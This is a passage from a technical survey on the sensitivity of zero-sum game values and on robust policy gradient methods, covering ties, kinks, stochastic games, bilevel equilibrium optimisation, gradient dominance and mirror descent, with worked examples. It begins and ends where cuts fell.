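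We divide the inequality by ε and let ε shrink to 0. Some subsequence of the x(ε) converges to a strategy x that is optimal in A, and the inequality still holds in the limit for every optimal y. So no limit of the quotient exceeds the max-min in Mills's formula. Exchanging the players shows that no limit is smaller than the corresponding min-max. Since a max-min never exceeds a min-max, all these quantities are equal.

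Ties matter most in a game where nothing is at stake. Take A = 0, so that every strategy is optimal for both players, and let B be

| | Agent plays left | Agent plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary plays top | 2 | 1 |
| Adversary plays bottom | 0 | −1 |

For ε > 0, the adversary prefers top and the agent prefers right, so val(εB) = ε. For ε < 0, every sign flips, so the adversary prefers bottom, the agent prefers left, and the value is 0. The value therefore has slope 1 for ε > 0 and slope 0 for ε < 0, with a kink at ε = 0.

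We can separate the two players' contributions. Each entry of B is the sum of a row term (1 for top, −1 for bottom) and a column term (1 for left, 0 for right), so

val(εB) = |ε| + min(ε, 0).

The adversary's tie contributes the V-shaped |ε|, and the agent's tie contributes min(ε, 0), whose kink points upwards. Their sum is max(ε, 0), whose kink points downwards because the V has the sharper kink. If we swap the rows and columns of B, the value becomes max(ε, 0) − |ε| = min(ε, 0), whose kink points upwards. The worst-case cost Φ cannot have an upward kink when the costs are smooth and the adversary's set is fixed. A designer who changes a game's rules to lower its value therefore cannot rely on weak convexity, although an agent training inside the game can.

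### Larger strategy sets and the need for a value

In 2001 Rosenberg and Sorin's *An Operator Approach to Zero-Sum Repeated Games* extended Mills's formula from matrices to games with compact strategy sets, using the same argument as above. The costs need not be differentiable or even continuous in either player's strategy, but they must be upper semicontinuous in the maximiser's strategy and lower semicontinuous in the minimiser's. The game must also have a value for every small ε ≥ 0.

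The formula can fail if the game has no value, meaning that the order of commitment matters. Meitz and Shapiro (2025), in *Minimax asymptotics*, give the example of matching pennies with an adversary who cannot randomise. The agent picks γ between −1 and 1, and the adversary then picks one of two strategies, with costs −γ and γ. The best guaranteed cost is 0, at γ = 0, where the two strategies tie. Suppose t > 0 is added to the cost of the first strategy. Taking the worst change among the tied best responses would predict an increase of t, but the increase is only t/2 because the agent can move to γ = t/2, where the costs −γ + t and γ are equal.

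The slope must also account for the agent's ability to adjust. When the cost is convex in the agent's choice and the optimum lies inside the range of allowed choices, Meitz and Shapiro show that the correct slope comes from the mixtures of tied best responses whose average gradient is zero. The same mixtures appear at any unconstrained minimum of Φ. In the example, the gradients are −1 and 1, so the only such mixture gives each response a weight of one half, and the average change is t/2.

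If the agent could choose only from the list −1, 0 and 1, it could not make the small move, and the increase would be t after all. This agrees with a rule for finite lists that Ekici (2003), in *On the Directional Differentiability Properties of the max-min Function*, takes from Demyanov and Vasilyev. Under this rule, the slope is the minimum, over the agent's optimal choices, of the maximum over the best responses to each.

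Meitz and Shapiro want these derivatives to study how errors in estimated costs affect the value of the game. Costs estimated from N samples differ randomly from the true costs by about 1/√N. When the agent's optimal choice and the mixture are both unique, the error in the estimated value is approximately normal, but with ties it generally is not. Suppose an agent has two actions that both truly cost 0, and each estimate has an independent normal error with standard deviation σ. The estimated value is the smaller of the two estimates, which averages about −0.56σ, so on average the game looks better for the agent than it is.

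### Stochastic games and the auxiliary matrices

In a game with many states, a change in the rules affects every visit to the altered state, and a change in the transition probabilities affects where the players go next. Attia and colleagues handle this by reducing the whole game to a single matrix game. They use the discount rate λ = 1 − γ, and they multiply the discounted total by λ, so that the value is a weighted average cost per step. A total of 50 at γ = 0.99 is an average of 0.5. (Their first player maximises, and so corresponds to the adversary.)

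The reduction comes from Attia and Oliu-Barton (2019), in *A formula for the value of a stochastic game*. A pure stationary strategy fixes one action in each state. Once both players fix such strategies i and j, the state follows a Markov chain with transition matrix Q and costs g, and the vector of average costs solves a linear system. By Cramer's rule, the average cost from the initial state k is a ratio of two determinants,

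Δᵏ(i, j) / Δ⁰(i, j),

where Δ⁰ is the determinant of I − (1−λ)Q, and Δᵏ is the same determinant with column k replaced by λg. The two auxiliary matrices list these determinants for all pairs (i, j).

A stationary strategy that randomises afresh in each state averages the numerators Δᵏ and the denominators Δ⁰ separately, rather than averaging their ratios, so the value of the stochastic game cannot be found by taking the value of the matrix of ratios. It can be found from the matrix W(z) = Δᵏ − zΔ⁰, where z is a number. Because the denominators are all positive, the ratio of the averages is at least z exactly when the average of Δᵏ − zΔ⁰ is at least 0. The value of the stochastic game is the unique z for which val(W(z)) = 0.

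The Big Match, a well-known example from 1957, shows how this works. At each step the adversary either continues or stops. If it continues, that step costs 0 when the agent plays left and 1 when the agent plays right. If it stops, every step from then on costs 1 when the agent played left, and 0 when the agent played right. After removing a common factor of λ², W(z) is

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
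| Stop | 1 − z | −z |
| Continue | −λz | λ(1 − z) |

At z = 1/2 the columns are (1/2, −λ/2) and (−1/2, λ/2). This game has value 0, and it is optimal for the agent to play left half the time and for the adversary to stop with probability λ/(1 + λ). The value of the Big Match is therefore 1/2 for every discount rate.

### The marginal value of a discounted game

Theorem 1 of Attia and colleagues comes from differentiating the equation val(W(v)) = 0. Let v be the value of the original game, and let ∂Δᵏ and ∂Δ⁰ be the entry-by-entry derivatives of the auxiliary matrices as the game changes. The marginal value is the unique z for which the matrix game

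∂Δᵏ − v ∂Δ⁰ − zΔ⁰

has value 0, when both players may use only strategies that are optimal in W(v). Costs, transition probabilities and the discount rate may all change at once. The theorem also holds for compact action sets with continuous costs and transitions. If only the costs change, it reduces to a simpler result that already followed from Rosenberg and Sorin's work. One takes the discounted game whose costs are the changes, and finds its value when each player may use only stationary strategies that were optimal originally.

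In the Big Match the optimal strategies are unique, so no maximisation remains and z is a ratio. Suppose that the cost of continuing against left rises by ε. Without the common factor, ∂Δᵏ has a single non-zero entry, λ, which the players reach with probability 1/(2(1 + λ)). The average of Δ⁰ is 2λ/(1 + λ). Dividing gives

[λ / (2(1 + λ))] / [2λ / (1 + λ)] = 1/4.

By the same calculation, raising the cost of the step in which the adversary stops against left has a marginal value of only λ/4, or 0.0025 at λ = 0.01, because that step happens at most once.

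To approximate the marginal value, one first computes v and then searches for z by repeatedly halving an interval. Each trial value of z requires solving one linear program, because Mills showed that a matrix game restricted to the optimal strategies of another can be written in that form. For rational data, the running time is polynomial in the number of pure stationary strategies, but this number grows exponentially with the number of states. With two actions per state, each player has 1,024 such strategies in a game of 10 states and about 10³⁰ in a game of 100 states. The method is therefore useful for understanding small games but far too slow for a simulated robot. In addition, v can be irrational, in which case the linear programs must handle algebraic numbers. *Values of Absorbing Recursive Games Express All Real Algebraic Numbers* (2026) uses the auxiliary matrices to show how varied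 such values can be.

The search interval comes from a bound on the marginal value. If costs are at most 1 in size, changing only the costs moves the average cost by at most the largest cost change. Changing the transition probabilities can move it by up to (1−λ)/λ times the size of the change in probabilities, summed over next states. With λ = 1−γ, this factor is 9 for γ = 0.9 and 99 for γ = 0.99.

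### When the discount rate goes to zero

The marginal values of a long-horizon discounted game can sometimes be computed in the undiscounted game instead, and vice versa. In the Big Match, the marginal values for costs and for the existing transitions converge, as λ goes to 0, to those of the undiscounted game. Attia and colleagues also prove that the two agree for cost changes in games where neither player has a choice, and for any game with only one state.

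Their smallest counterexample has two states and one decision, which we can give to the adversary. In the first state it can stay, at a cost to the agent of 1 per step, or move to the second state, at a cost of 0 for that step. In the second state every step costs 1 + ε forever. Staying yields an average cost of 1 and moving yields (1−λ)(1+ε), so

v = (1−λ)(1+ε) if ε ≥ λ/(1−λ), and v = 1 otherwise.

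For every discount rate λ > 0, the value stays exactly 1 when ε is small enough. The derivative at ε = 0 is therefore 0, and so is its limit as λ → 0. In the undiscounted game, the lost step has no weight, so the value is 1 + ε for ε ≥ 0 and the derivative is 1.

At λ = 0.01 the threshold λ/(1−λ) is about 0.0101. The table compares the true value with what each derivative predicts.

| ε | True value at λ = 0.01 | Predicted by the discounted derivative | Predicted by the undiscounted derivative |
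|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 1 | 1 | 1.005 |
| 0.02 | 1.0098 | 1 | 1.02 |
| 0.05 | 1.0395 | 1 | 1.05 |
| 0.2 | 1.188 | 1 | 1.2 |

The discounted derivative at ε = 0 is exact up to ε = λ/(1−λ), where the value has a kink and its slope jumps from 0 to 0.99. Beyond the kink, this derivative misses the whole change in value, and from about ε = 0.0204 onwards the undiscounted derivative is more accurate, even though the game is discounted. The value is smooth at ε = 0, but the kink moves towards 0 as the horizon lengthens.

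This is likely to be common in long-horizon problems. A one-off cost, such as the step the adversary gives up to move, is weighted by only λ in the average, so strategies that differ only in one-off costs almost tie. A small error in the recurring costs is then enough to change which strategy is best.

The opposite mistake is possible when transitions change. Suppose that a state costs nothing and the process never leaves it, and that a modelling error introduces a probability ε per step of falling into a trap that costs 1 per step forever. The average cost is (1−λ)ε / (λ + ε − λε). Its derivative at ε = 0 is (1−λ)/λ, which is 99 when λ = 0.01. For ε = 0.01 the derivative gives an estimate of 0.99, but the true average cost is about 0.50. For ε = 0.05 the estimate is 4.95, although no step costs more than 1. In both examples the derivative is reliable only when ε is much smaller than λ.

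Perturbations like the second, which create a previously impossible transition, are the difficult ones. If a perturbation only rescales existing transitions between different states, results by Eilon Solan imply that the marginal values stay bounded as λ goes to 0. Their limit then exists, and Theorem 2 of Attia and colleagues characterises it, but it need not equal the undiscounted marginal value, as the two-state example shows. For the undiscounted game, Attia and colleagues implicitly differentiate a polynomial equation that links ε to the value near ε = 0, provided the value is continuous there and the derivative of the polynomial with respect to the value is not zero.

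The discount rate can be the parameter that changes. Attia and colleagues cite a game by Elon Kohlberg whose value at discount rate λ is 1/(1 + √λ). Its slope with respect to λ is about −4.1 at λ = 0.01 and about −49 at λ = 0.0001, and it tends to −∞ as λ approaches 0.

For a designer with a horizon of 100 steps, it makes sense to compare the modelling error with λ before trusting a marginal value. If costs are uncertain by 5%, it is safer to solve the game again with the altered costs. Attia and colleagues leave open exactly when the limit and the derivative can be exchanged.

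### Differentiating through an equilibrium

Mills's formula gives the derivative of the value but not how the optimal strategies change. That is enough for a designer who cares only about the value, but other goals depend on what the players do, such as keeping a security robot out of private areas while it plays well against an intruder. The designer then chooses the game's parameters x to minimise a function f of x and both players' equilibrium policies in the resulting game. Such problems, with one optimisation nested inside another, are called bilevel.

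Ties cause more trouble here than they do for the value. In the game εB above, the adversary's optimal action switches from bottom to top as ε crosses 0. If the designer is penalised whenever the adversary plays top, the cost jumps from 0 to 1, so f is not even continuous in ε.

Zheng, King and Lu (2026), in *Bilevel Optimization over Saddle Points of Zero-Sum Markov Games*, avoid the jump by adding a strongly curved term, such as entropy, to each player's objective in every state. They prove that the equilibrium policies are then unique for each x. These policies also move gradually. For one-shot games with a similar penalty of weight 1/η, an inequality in *Beyond Pessimism* (2026) implies that if no entry of the cost matrix changes by more than δ, the absolute changes in the two equilibrium policies' probabilities sum to at most 2ηδ. This bound becomes useless as the penalty weight approaches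 zero.

The direct way to find the gradient of f is to write down the conditions that define the equilibrium, differentiate them with respect to x, and solve for the rate at which the policies move. This requires inverting a matrix of second derivatives, which is expensive for large policies. Some earlier methods for these games did this. Others used only first derivatives, but without a proof that they converge on the designer's original problem. Zheng and colleagues, who also use only first derivatives, measure how far a pair of policies is from equilibrium with the Nikaido–Isoda function

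G(x, π, ν) = max over ν′ of J(x, π, ν′) − min over π′ of J(x, π′, ν).

It adds up what each player could gain by switching to a best response, so it is never negative and is zero only at an equilibrium. Their algorithm, called PANDA, minimises f + μG for a large weight μ. Each round has the following steps:

1. Improve approximate best responses to the current policies by policy gradient.
2. Hold these responses fixed and move the current policies to reduce f/μ + G, repeating both steps several times.
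3. Move x against the gradient of f + μG, again with all policies held fixed.

The last step accounts for the movement of the equilibrium even though it holds the policies fixed, and a one-dimensional example shows why. Suppose that the equilibrium is the single number y = x, that f = y²/2, and that the distance from equilibrium is G = (y − x)²/2. The true gradient of the designer's cost is x. Minimising f + μG over y gives y = μx/(1 + μ), and the gradient with respect to x, with y held fixed, is μ(x − y) = μx/(1 + μ). For μ = 10 this is 91% of the true gradient. Including f in the minimisation moves y slightly off equilibrium, and μ times that gap approximates the rate at which f changes as the equilibrium moves. In the general case, too, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/μ.

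To bring the average squared gradient down to ε, PANDA needs on the order of 1/ε rounds and 1/ε³ samples, up to logarithmic factors. The proof relies on several assumptions beyond regularisation:

- The designer controls only the costs of the game, which must vary smoothly with x. Transitions stay fixed.
- Every action keeps at least some fixed positive probability in every state, and play can start in any state.
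- f and J are twice differentiable, and their second derivatives do not change too fast.
- For every small enough c, the sum cf + G satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which means that its gap to the minimum is at most a constant times its squared gradient.

The last assumption is the hardest to check. Zheng and colleagues prove a version of it for G alone, but their constant depends on the policies and can be tiny. With five equally likely starting states, a discount factor of 0.9, entropy weights of 0.1 and no action probability below 0.1, their formula guarantees a constant of 8 × 10⁻⁷. The constant also shrinks in proportion to the entropy weights, so the guarantee disappears as the regularised game approaches the original one. The first assumption excludes the many robust problems in which the uncertain part of the game is the transition kernel.

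In experiments averaged over three random seeds, PANDA did better than three earlier methods. On a random game with five states and three actions per player, it came close to a baseline that computed exact gradients. A weight of μ = 1 left the players far from equilibrium, while μ = 10 brought them close to it but met the designer's goal slightly less well. In a pursuit game on grids of 5 × 5 and 20 × 20 cells, PANDA was also the best at keeping the pursuer out of restricted cells.

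## First view: the gradient against one worst-case adversary is enough

The simplest way to train against a worst case is to ignore the kinks in Φ and follow the gradient against one worst-case kernel, as in the first section. If several kernels tie, the algorithm uses whichever it finds first. Supporters of this view can point out that the result is always at least a subgradient of Φ, and that such steps lead to the global optimum in small problems with suitable uncertainty sets.

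### The gradient for contamination sets

*Policy Gradient Method For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zou, 2022) derives the robust policy gradient for a simple kind of uncertainty set. The designer starts from one nominal kernel, such as a simulator's. At every step, with a small probability R, nature may choose the next state. The next state follows the distribution (1−R)p + Rq, where p is the nominal distribution and q is any distribution. This R-contamination set is (s, a)-rectangular.

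Nature's best choice is always to send the process to the state with the highest worst-case cost. If V(s) is the worst-case expected cost from state s, then

V(s) = Σ π(a | s) [c(s, a) + γ(1−R) Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) + γR max V],

where the outer sum runs over actions and the inner sum over next states. Call the costliest state z. Differentiating both sides gives

∇Φ = H(start) / (1 − γ + γR) + γR · H(z) / [(1−γ)(1 − γ + γR)].

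Here H(x) is the sum of d(s) ∇π(a | s) Q(s, a) over all states and actions. Q(s, a) is the worst-case expected cost of taking action a in state s, and d(s) is the fraction of time the process spends in s when it starts from x and follows the nominal kernel with the smaller discount factor γ(1−R). The first term covers the time before nature's first intervention. The second covers everything after it, because each intervention restarts the process at z.

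With γ = 0.9 and R = 0.1, the two weights are about 5.3 and 4.7. Nature intervenes in one step out of ten, but almost half of the total weight is on how the agent behaves after nature has sent it to the worst state. With γ = 0.99, that share is 91%.

Wang and Zou prove that this vector is the gradient of Φ at almost every parameter setting and a local subgradient at the rest. The policy can be any differentiable function of its parameters with bounded slope, which covers many neural networks. They also correct an earlier derivation that used the ordinary Q instead of the worst-case Q. By Danskin's theorem, an algorithm doesn't need to account for how the worst-case kernel changes with the policy, but it still has to use that kernel.

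Contamination sets are a rather easy test, however. Wang, Ho and Petrik show that they reduce to an ordinary MDP with a smaller discount factor. The reason is that the term γR max V is the same for every state and action. Let U(s) be the ordinary expected cost from s under the nominal kernel with discount factor γ(1−R). Solving the equation above gives

V(s) = U(s) + γR/(1−γ) · max U.

An ordinary MDP has a policy that minimises U from every state, and this policy also minimises V. A designer could therefore avoid kinks by training on the smooth function U, with a discount factor of 0.81 instead of 0.9.

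### A kink worked through

A small example shows what happens at a tie. State s0 costs nothing and leads to state A or state B with equal probability, whatever the agent does. The agent's expected cost is a from A and b from B, and the process then ends. The agent can lower a by behaving better in A, and b by behaving better in B. The discount factor is 0.9, and nature may redirect 10% of the moves out of s0 but cannot intervene elsewhere. The worst-case cost is

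Φ = 0.9 [0.9 (a + b)/2 + 0.1 max(a, b)] = 0.405 (a + b) + 0.09 max(a, b).

If a is larger than b, nature sends the redirected moves to A, so the process reaches A with probability 0.55 and the slope of Φ in a is 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.495. If a is smaller than b, the process reaches A with probability 0.45 and the slope is 0.405. Φ has a kink at a = b, where the gradient with respect to (a, b) is (0.495, 0.405) against one worst-case kernel and (0.405, 0.495) against the other.

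Suppose that a = b = 0.5, so that Φ = 0.45, and that the algorithm finds the kernel that favours A. A step of size 0.1 changes a to 0.4505 and b to 0.4595, and Φ falls to 0.41. The other kernel would give the same worst-case cost, with a and b exchanged. The tie is harmless because a descent step with either gradient lowers both costs. In matching pennies, by contrast, the tied gradients are 2 and −2, so a step that improves the agent's result against one best response worsens it against the other.

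### Why any worst case gives a subgradient

Li, Lan and Zhao prove the subgradient property with a short argument that starts like the proof of Danskin's theorem. If P* is a worst-case kernel for π, then for any other policy π′

Φ(π′) − Φ(π) ≥ J(π′, P*) − J(π, P*).

The kernel is the same in both terms on the right, so a standard identity for ordinary MDPs, the performance difference lemma, applies. It says that the right-hand side equals

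1/(1−γ) · Σ d′(s) [π′(a | s) − π(a | s)] Q(s, a),

summed over states and actions. Here d′ is the fraction of time that π′ spends in each state under P*, and Q is the expected cost of each action under π and P*. If we replace d′ with d, the corresponding fraction for π, the sum becomes g · (π′ − π), where g is the usual policy gradient against P*. The difference between d′ and d is at most proportional to the distance between the two policies, so the replacement causes only a second-order error. Hence g is a local subgradient, whether or not other kernels tie with P*.

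The claim that Φ is differentiable almost everywhere needs care when the parameters are the action probabilities themselves. These probabilities sum to 1 in each state, so the set of policies has lower dimension than the space around it. With one state and two actions, for example, the policy set is a line segment in the plane. Every part of a segment has zero area, so the kinks would have zero area even if they filled the segment. Li, Lan and Zhao therefore measure the kinks within the policy set, by length in this example, and show that this measure is also zero.

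Φ has no kink where the worst-case kernel is unique, and uniqueness depends largely on the shape of the uncertainty set. At each state-action pair, nature chooses the transition probabilities to maximise the expected value of V at the next state, which is linear in those probabilities. With three possible next states, a contamination set is a triangle, and nature has more than one best choice whenever two states tie for the highest V. If the set is a disc, nature has more than one best choice only when V is the same at all three states, so kinks are much rarer.

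### The price of finding the worst case

A robust gradient step would be of little use if finding the worst-case kernel took far longer than the step itself. Kumar, Derman and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes*, give an explicit formula when the uncertainty set is a ball around a nominal kernel. For a Euclidean ball of radius β at each state-action pair, the formula in terms of costs is

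P(s′ | s, a) = P₀(s′ | s, a) + β (V(s′) − m) / κ,

where m is the mean of V over the states and κ is the square root of the summed squared deviations from m. Nature moves probability from cheap states to expensive ones, in the same proportions at every state-action pair. Only the radius may differ. Suppose that the three states have worst-case costs 0, 1 and 2, that each is equally likely under the nominal kernel, and that β = 0.1. The worst-case probabilities are then about 0.263, 0.333 and 0.404, and the expected next cost rises from 1 to 1.14. The formula does not prevent negative probabilities, so it is exact only when β is small enough.

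With S states and A actions, computing a robust gradient this way takes on the order of S²A operations, ignoring logarithmic factors, the same as for an ordinary gradient. Kumar and colleagues compare this with general convex solvers, which need about S⁴A operations for (s, a)-rectangular sets and S⁴A³ for s-rectangular ones. For 100 states and 10 actions, the three counts are roughly 10⁵, 10⁹ and 10¹¹. In their experiments, the formula made robust updates about 100 times faster than earlier methods.

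### Gradient dominance

The worst-case cost Φ is not convex, but it has a property called gradient dominance, which bounds a policy's gap to the global optimum by a measure of how much a small step could still achieve. An algorithm that uses only local slopes therefore won't get stuck at a poor local minimum. Agarwal and colleagues had already used this property to show the same for ordinary MDPs.

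Let π be the current policy, π* the best one, P* any worst-case kernel for π, and g the gradient against P*. Let F(π) be the largest value of (π − π̂) · g over all policies π̂, which is the largest possible reduction in cost under the linear approximation.

1. Since P* may not be the worst kernel for π*, we have Φ(π*) ≥ J(π*, P*). The gap Φ(π) − Φ(π*) is therefore at most J(π, P*) − J(π*, P*).
2. By the performance difference lemma, this difference is a weighted sum, over states, of how much π* improves on π in each state. The weights are the fractions of time that π* spends in the states.
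3. F(π) is a similar sum, but it uses the best possible improvement in each state and the fractions of time that π spends there.
4. If training starts in state s with probability μ(s), then π spends at least a fraction (1−γ)μ(s) of its time there. The weights in step 2 are thus at most 1/((1−γ)μ_min) times those in step 3, where μ_min is the smallest starting probability.

The result is Φ(π) − Φ(π*) ≤ F(π) / ((1−γ) μ_min), and Wang and Zou obtain the same constant, 1/((1−γ) μ_min). The constant is 50 for γ = 0.9 and five equally likely starting states, so F = 0.01 guarantees a gap of at most 0.5, when the total cost can be as high as 10. For γ = 0.99 and 1,000 equally likely starting states, the constant is 100,000. The starting distribution matters because an agent that never visits a state receives no gradient there. A designer who cares about a single starting state should still begin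 some training episodes in each of the others.

The gap in step 1 can be large, because nature may respond to an improvement. In an example by Li, Lan and Zhao, nature sends the process from a hub to either state A or state B, after which it returns to the hub. Suppose the agent's current action in A costs 3, a free action is also available there, and every action in B costs 1. Nature chooses A, and with γ = 0.9 the worst-case cost from the hub is 14.2. Against that kernel, switching to the free action would reduce the cost to 0, but nature would then send the process to B, and the cost would be 4.7. The gradient against the old kernel still points in the right direction, but it exaggerates the gain.

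Gradient dominance implies that π is globally optimal if F(π) is zero for even one worst-case kernel. The converse fails, because F need not be zero at an optimum that lies on a kink. In matching pennies, p = 1/2 is optimal, but the gradient against heads there is 2, so the linear approximation predicts a reduction of 1 from moving to p = 0. An algorithm therefore cannot rely on F becoming small, and convergence proofs need another measure of progress.

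### Shrinking steps and the Moreau envelope

The agent in matching pennies oscillated endlessly because its step size was fixed. If the steps shrink, so do the jumps across the kink. For example, an agent that starts at p = 0.65 and uses a step size of 0.1/t at step t moves to 0.45, 0.55, 0.483, 0.533, 0.493 and so on. After the first crossing, p is never further from 1/2 than the length of the last move, 0.2/t. Wang and Zou prove that their method converges to a global optimum if the step sizes add up to infinity while their squares have a finite sum, as with 1/t. The first condition lets the agent travel as far as it needs to, and the second keeps the total effect of overshooting finite. This result does not include a convergence rate, so they smooth the objective to obtain one, an approach that belongs with the third view.

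Wang, Ho and Petrik obtain a rate without changing the problem that the algorithm solves. They use the Moreau envelope of Φ only in the proof, to measure progress. For a parameter λ > 0 it is

Φ_λ(π) = min over π̂ of [Φ(π̂) + ‖π − π̂‖² / (2λ)].

The agent may move to a better policy nearby but incurs a penalty for the distance. In matching pennies with λ = 0.05, the envelope equals 10(p − 1/2)² when p is within 0.1 of 1/2, and |2p − 1| − 0.1 elsewhere. This rounds the bottom of the V and keeps the minimum at p = 1/2. At p = 0.52, Φ has slope 2, as it does everywhere to the right of the kink, but the envelope has slope 0.4, which correctly indicates that the optimum is close.

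Since Φ is ℓ-weakly convex, the choice λ = 1/(2ℓ) makes the best nearby policy π̂ unique. The envelope is then differentiable, with gradient 2ℓ(π − π̂). Weak convexity gives

g · (π − π̂) ≥ ℓ ‖π − π̂‖²

for every subgradient g at π, including the gradient against any one worst-case kernel. A small step against g therefore brings the policy closer to π̂, even if it raises Φ. After a step of size α, the envelope satisfies

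Φ_λ(new policy) ≤ Φ_λ(π) − (α/2) ‖∇Φ_λ(π)‖² + ℓα²L²,

where L is the Lipschitz constant of Φ. The middle term is the progress and the last is the cost of overshooting. Over T steps of size proportional to 1/√T, the average of ‖∇Φ_λ‖² shrinks like 1/√T, so the smallest gradient shrinks like T to the power −1/4.

Gradient dominance then implies that the gap in cost is small when the envelope gradient is small. Reducing the gap to ε takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ steps, so halving ε takes 16 times as many.

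The full algorithm, Double-Loop Robust Policy Gradient, searches for a nearly worst-case kernel before each policy step, using either dynamic programming or gradient ascent on the transition probabilities. The tolerance for each search is at most γ times the previous one, because errors in the adversary can otherwise destabilize the policy updates. Li, Kuhn and Sutter replace the gradient ascent with a method that moves the kernel part of the way towards the one that optimizes a linear approximation of the adversary's objective. For one policy on random problems with 400 states, this method found the worst case in 1,120 seconds, compared with 5,328 for gradient ascent.

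The guarantee is a poor estimate of actual running time. For two actions, five equally likely starting states and γ = 0.9, the formula of Wang, Ho and Petrik requires more than 10²² steps to guarantee an error of 1, when the largest possible cost is 10. The method does far better in practice, where its error relative to the exact solution fell to about zero on randomly generated problems of three sizes, with 50 instances of each.

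### Mirror descent

Li, Lan and Zhao avoid the gradient of Φ. For (s, a)-rectangular sets, the gradient against a worst-case kernel has the entries d(s) Q(s, a)/(1−γ), where Q is the worst-case cost of each action. Tied kernels have the same Q and differ only in the visiting fractions d(s). In the example with states A and B, the tied gradients differ only because one kernel sends the agent to A more often and the other sends it to B more often. Their method, robust policy mirror descent, leaves out d(s), so its update is the same whichever worst-case kernel the algorithm finds.

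In each state, the new policy minimises the average of ηQ(s, a) over actions plus a penalty for moving away from the old policy. When the penalty is relative entropy, a common choice, the method multiplies each action's probability by e^(−ηQ(s, a)) and rescales. For two equally likely actions with worst-case costs 5 and 4 and η = 1, the probability of the lower-cost action rises from 0.5 to 0.73.

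Such a step cannot raise the worst-case cost from any state, however large η is. Li, Lan and Zhao show that for any two policies π and π′, the change in worst-case cost is at most

1/(1−γ) · Σ d″(s) [π′(a | s) − π(a | s)] Q(s, a),

where Q belongs to the old policy π, and d″ is the fraction of time that π′ spends in each state under its own worst-case kernel. The update lowers the average of Q in every state or leaves it unchanged, so no term of the sum over states is positive.

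The same inequality also supports using the plain gradient. When the parameters are the action probabilities, a projected gradient step never raises the average of Q in any state, and d(s) affects only how far the policy moves there. With an (s, a)-rectangular set and an exact worst case, a gradient step against any tied kernel therefore never increases Φ. The oscillation in matching pennies requires an opponent that commits before it sees the agent's action, and (s, a)-rectangularity excludes such opponents.

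Mirror descent also converges much faster. If η grows by a sufficient factor at every step, the error after k steps is at most proportional to

(1 − (1−γ)/M)ᵏ,

where M bounds how much more often the optimal policy visits any state than the process starts there. With five equally likely starting states, M is at most 5, and for γ = 0.9 the bound falls by 2% per step. Ten times more accuracy costs about 114 extra steps, whereas a rate of 1/ε⁴ would require 10,000 times as many. In general the number of steps is of order log(1/ε). The required growth in η is extreme, however. A safe choice in this example multiplies η by about 51 at every step, so that after a few steps the method simply picks the action with the lowest worst-case cost in each state. With a constant η, the method still converges, but the error falls only like 1/√k, or like 1/k if η is large enough.

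### Learned opponents

The argument for gradient dominance also applies to zero-sum Markov games. Once the adversary's policy is fixed, the agent faces an ordinary MDP, and all four steps still hold with ν in place of P. The adversary chooses its action probabilities separately in each state, much as nature chooses the kernel separately in each state when the uncertainty set is s-rectangular. Li, Kuhn and Sutter adapted their own gradient dominance lemma from research on games with several learners and a fixed kernel, replacing the second learner with the uncertain kernel.

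In a game, computing a best response before every policy step means solving a full reinforcement learning problem each time. Many algorithms instead update the two players in turn, which is faster but can cause oscillation. The usual remedy is to give the adversary a larger step size than the agent, so that it stays close to a best response as the agent slowly changes. Wang, Ho and Petrik cite several examples, including a 2020 paper on competitive reinforcement learning by Constantinos Daskalakis, Dylan Foster and Noah Golowich. Such an adversary is never exactly worst-case, and how that error affects the gradient is a separate question.

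### Where the guarantees stop

The convergence results above are for tabular policies, which have a separate set of probabilities for every state. A neural network shares parameters between states, so lowering the cost in one state may raise it in another. The proofs rely on improvement in every state, which may then be impossible. The gradient against one worst-case kernel is still a subgradient, but neither gradient dominance nor the argument about ties in mirror descent carries over.

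Most of the results also need rectangular sets, which can be unrealistic. If one parameter, such as the friction of a floor, affects every transition, nature should not be able to choose it separately in each state. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular L_p Robust Markov Decision Processes*, compare a rectangular set to a cube drawn around a ball. The corners of the cube are kernels in which every transition is as bad as possible at once, and they take up more of the cube as the dimension grows. The ball fills 52% of the cube in three dimensions but only 0.25% in ten. Guarding against the corners makes policies too cautious. Li, Kuhn and Sutter cite figures from a problem about when to repair a machine, where policies trained on rectangular versions of a non-rectangular set cost up to 30% more in later use than those from an approximate method for the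 original set. For (s, a)-rectangular versions, the increase was up to 60%.

Without rectangularity, the worst-case cost no longer satisfies an equation like the one for V above, because nature's best choice in one state depends on its choices in others. Dynamic programming then solves the problem for the smallest rectangular set that contains the original, and so overestimates the worst case. Li, Kuhn and Sutter search for the true worst case by gradient ascent on the kernel, adding random noise to help the search escape local maxima. The number of steps their theorem requires grows exponentially with the number of uncertain parameters. On a 25-cell grid, the search took 310 to 430 seconds for a single policy, and the agent would need a new search after every policy step.

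The worst case may be easier to find for some non-rectangular sets. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues study sets in which all transitions share one budget for deviating from the nominal kernel. They argue that the usual hardness proof does not apply to these sets because the proof needs many separate constraints. Each set is a union of rectangular balls, one for every way of dividing the budget among state-action pairs, and this leads to an algorithm for finding the worst case.

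Even a perfect adversary would not make the gradient method reliable here. Wang, Ho and Petrik state their convergence theorem for any compact uncertainty set, and Li, Kuhn and Sutter state theirs for non-rectangular sets too. Li, Kuhn and Sutter object that the earlier proof assumes each policy has only finitely many worst-case kernels, but both proofs have a more serious gap. When the envelope's gradient is small, a nearby policy has a subgradient under which no change of policy gives much first-order improvement. Gradient dominance applies only if this subgradient is the gradient against a single worst-case kernel, but at a kink it may be an average of the gradients against several.

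If the set is convex and s-rectangular and every state has a positive starting probability, one kernel can reproduce any such average, and the conclusion holds. The conclusion can fail when the kernels are linked. In the two-kernel trap from the first section, the envelope's gradient is zero at the policy where the agent is stuck, although another policy's cost is lower by 1. Giving every state a small starting probability, or every transition a small probability, meets the theorems' other conditions but does not remove the trap, because the cost still rises at a positive rate in every direction the agent can take.

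## Second view: all tied best responses must be counted

The proofs behind the first view allow a gradient step to raise the worst-case cost, as long as the policy moves closer to a better one. At some kinks, a small step against the gradient at one worst case can fail to lower the worst-case cost, though many researchers believed it always would. Supporters of the second view conclude that an algorithm should collect several of the tied best responses and pick a direction that lowers the cost against all of them.

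### A corollary that does not follow

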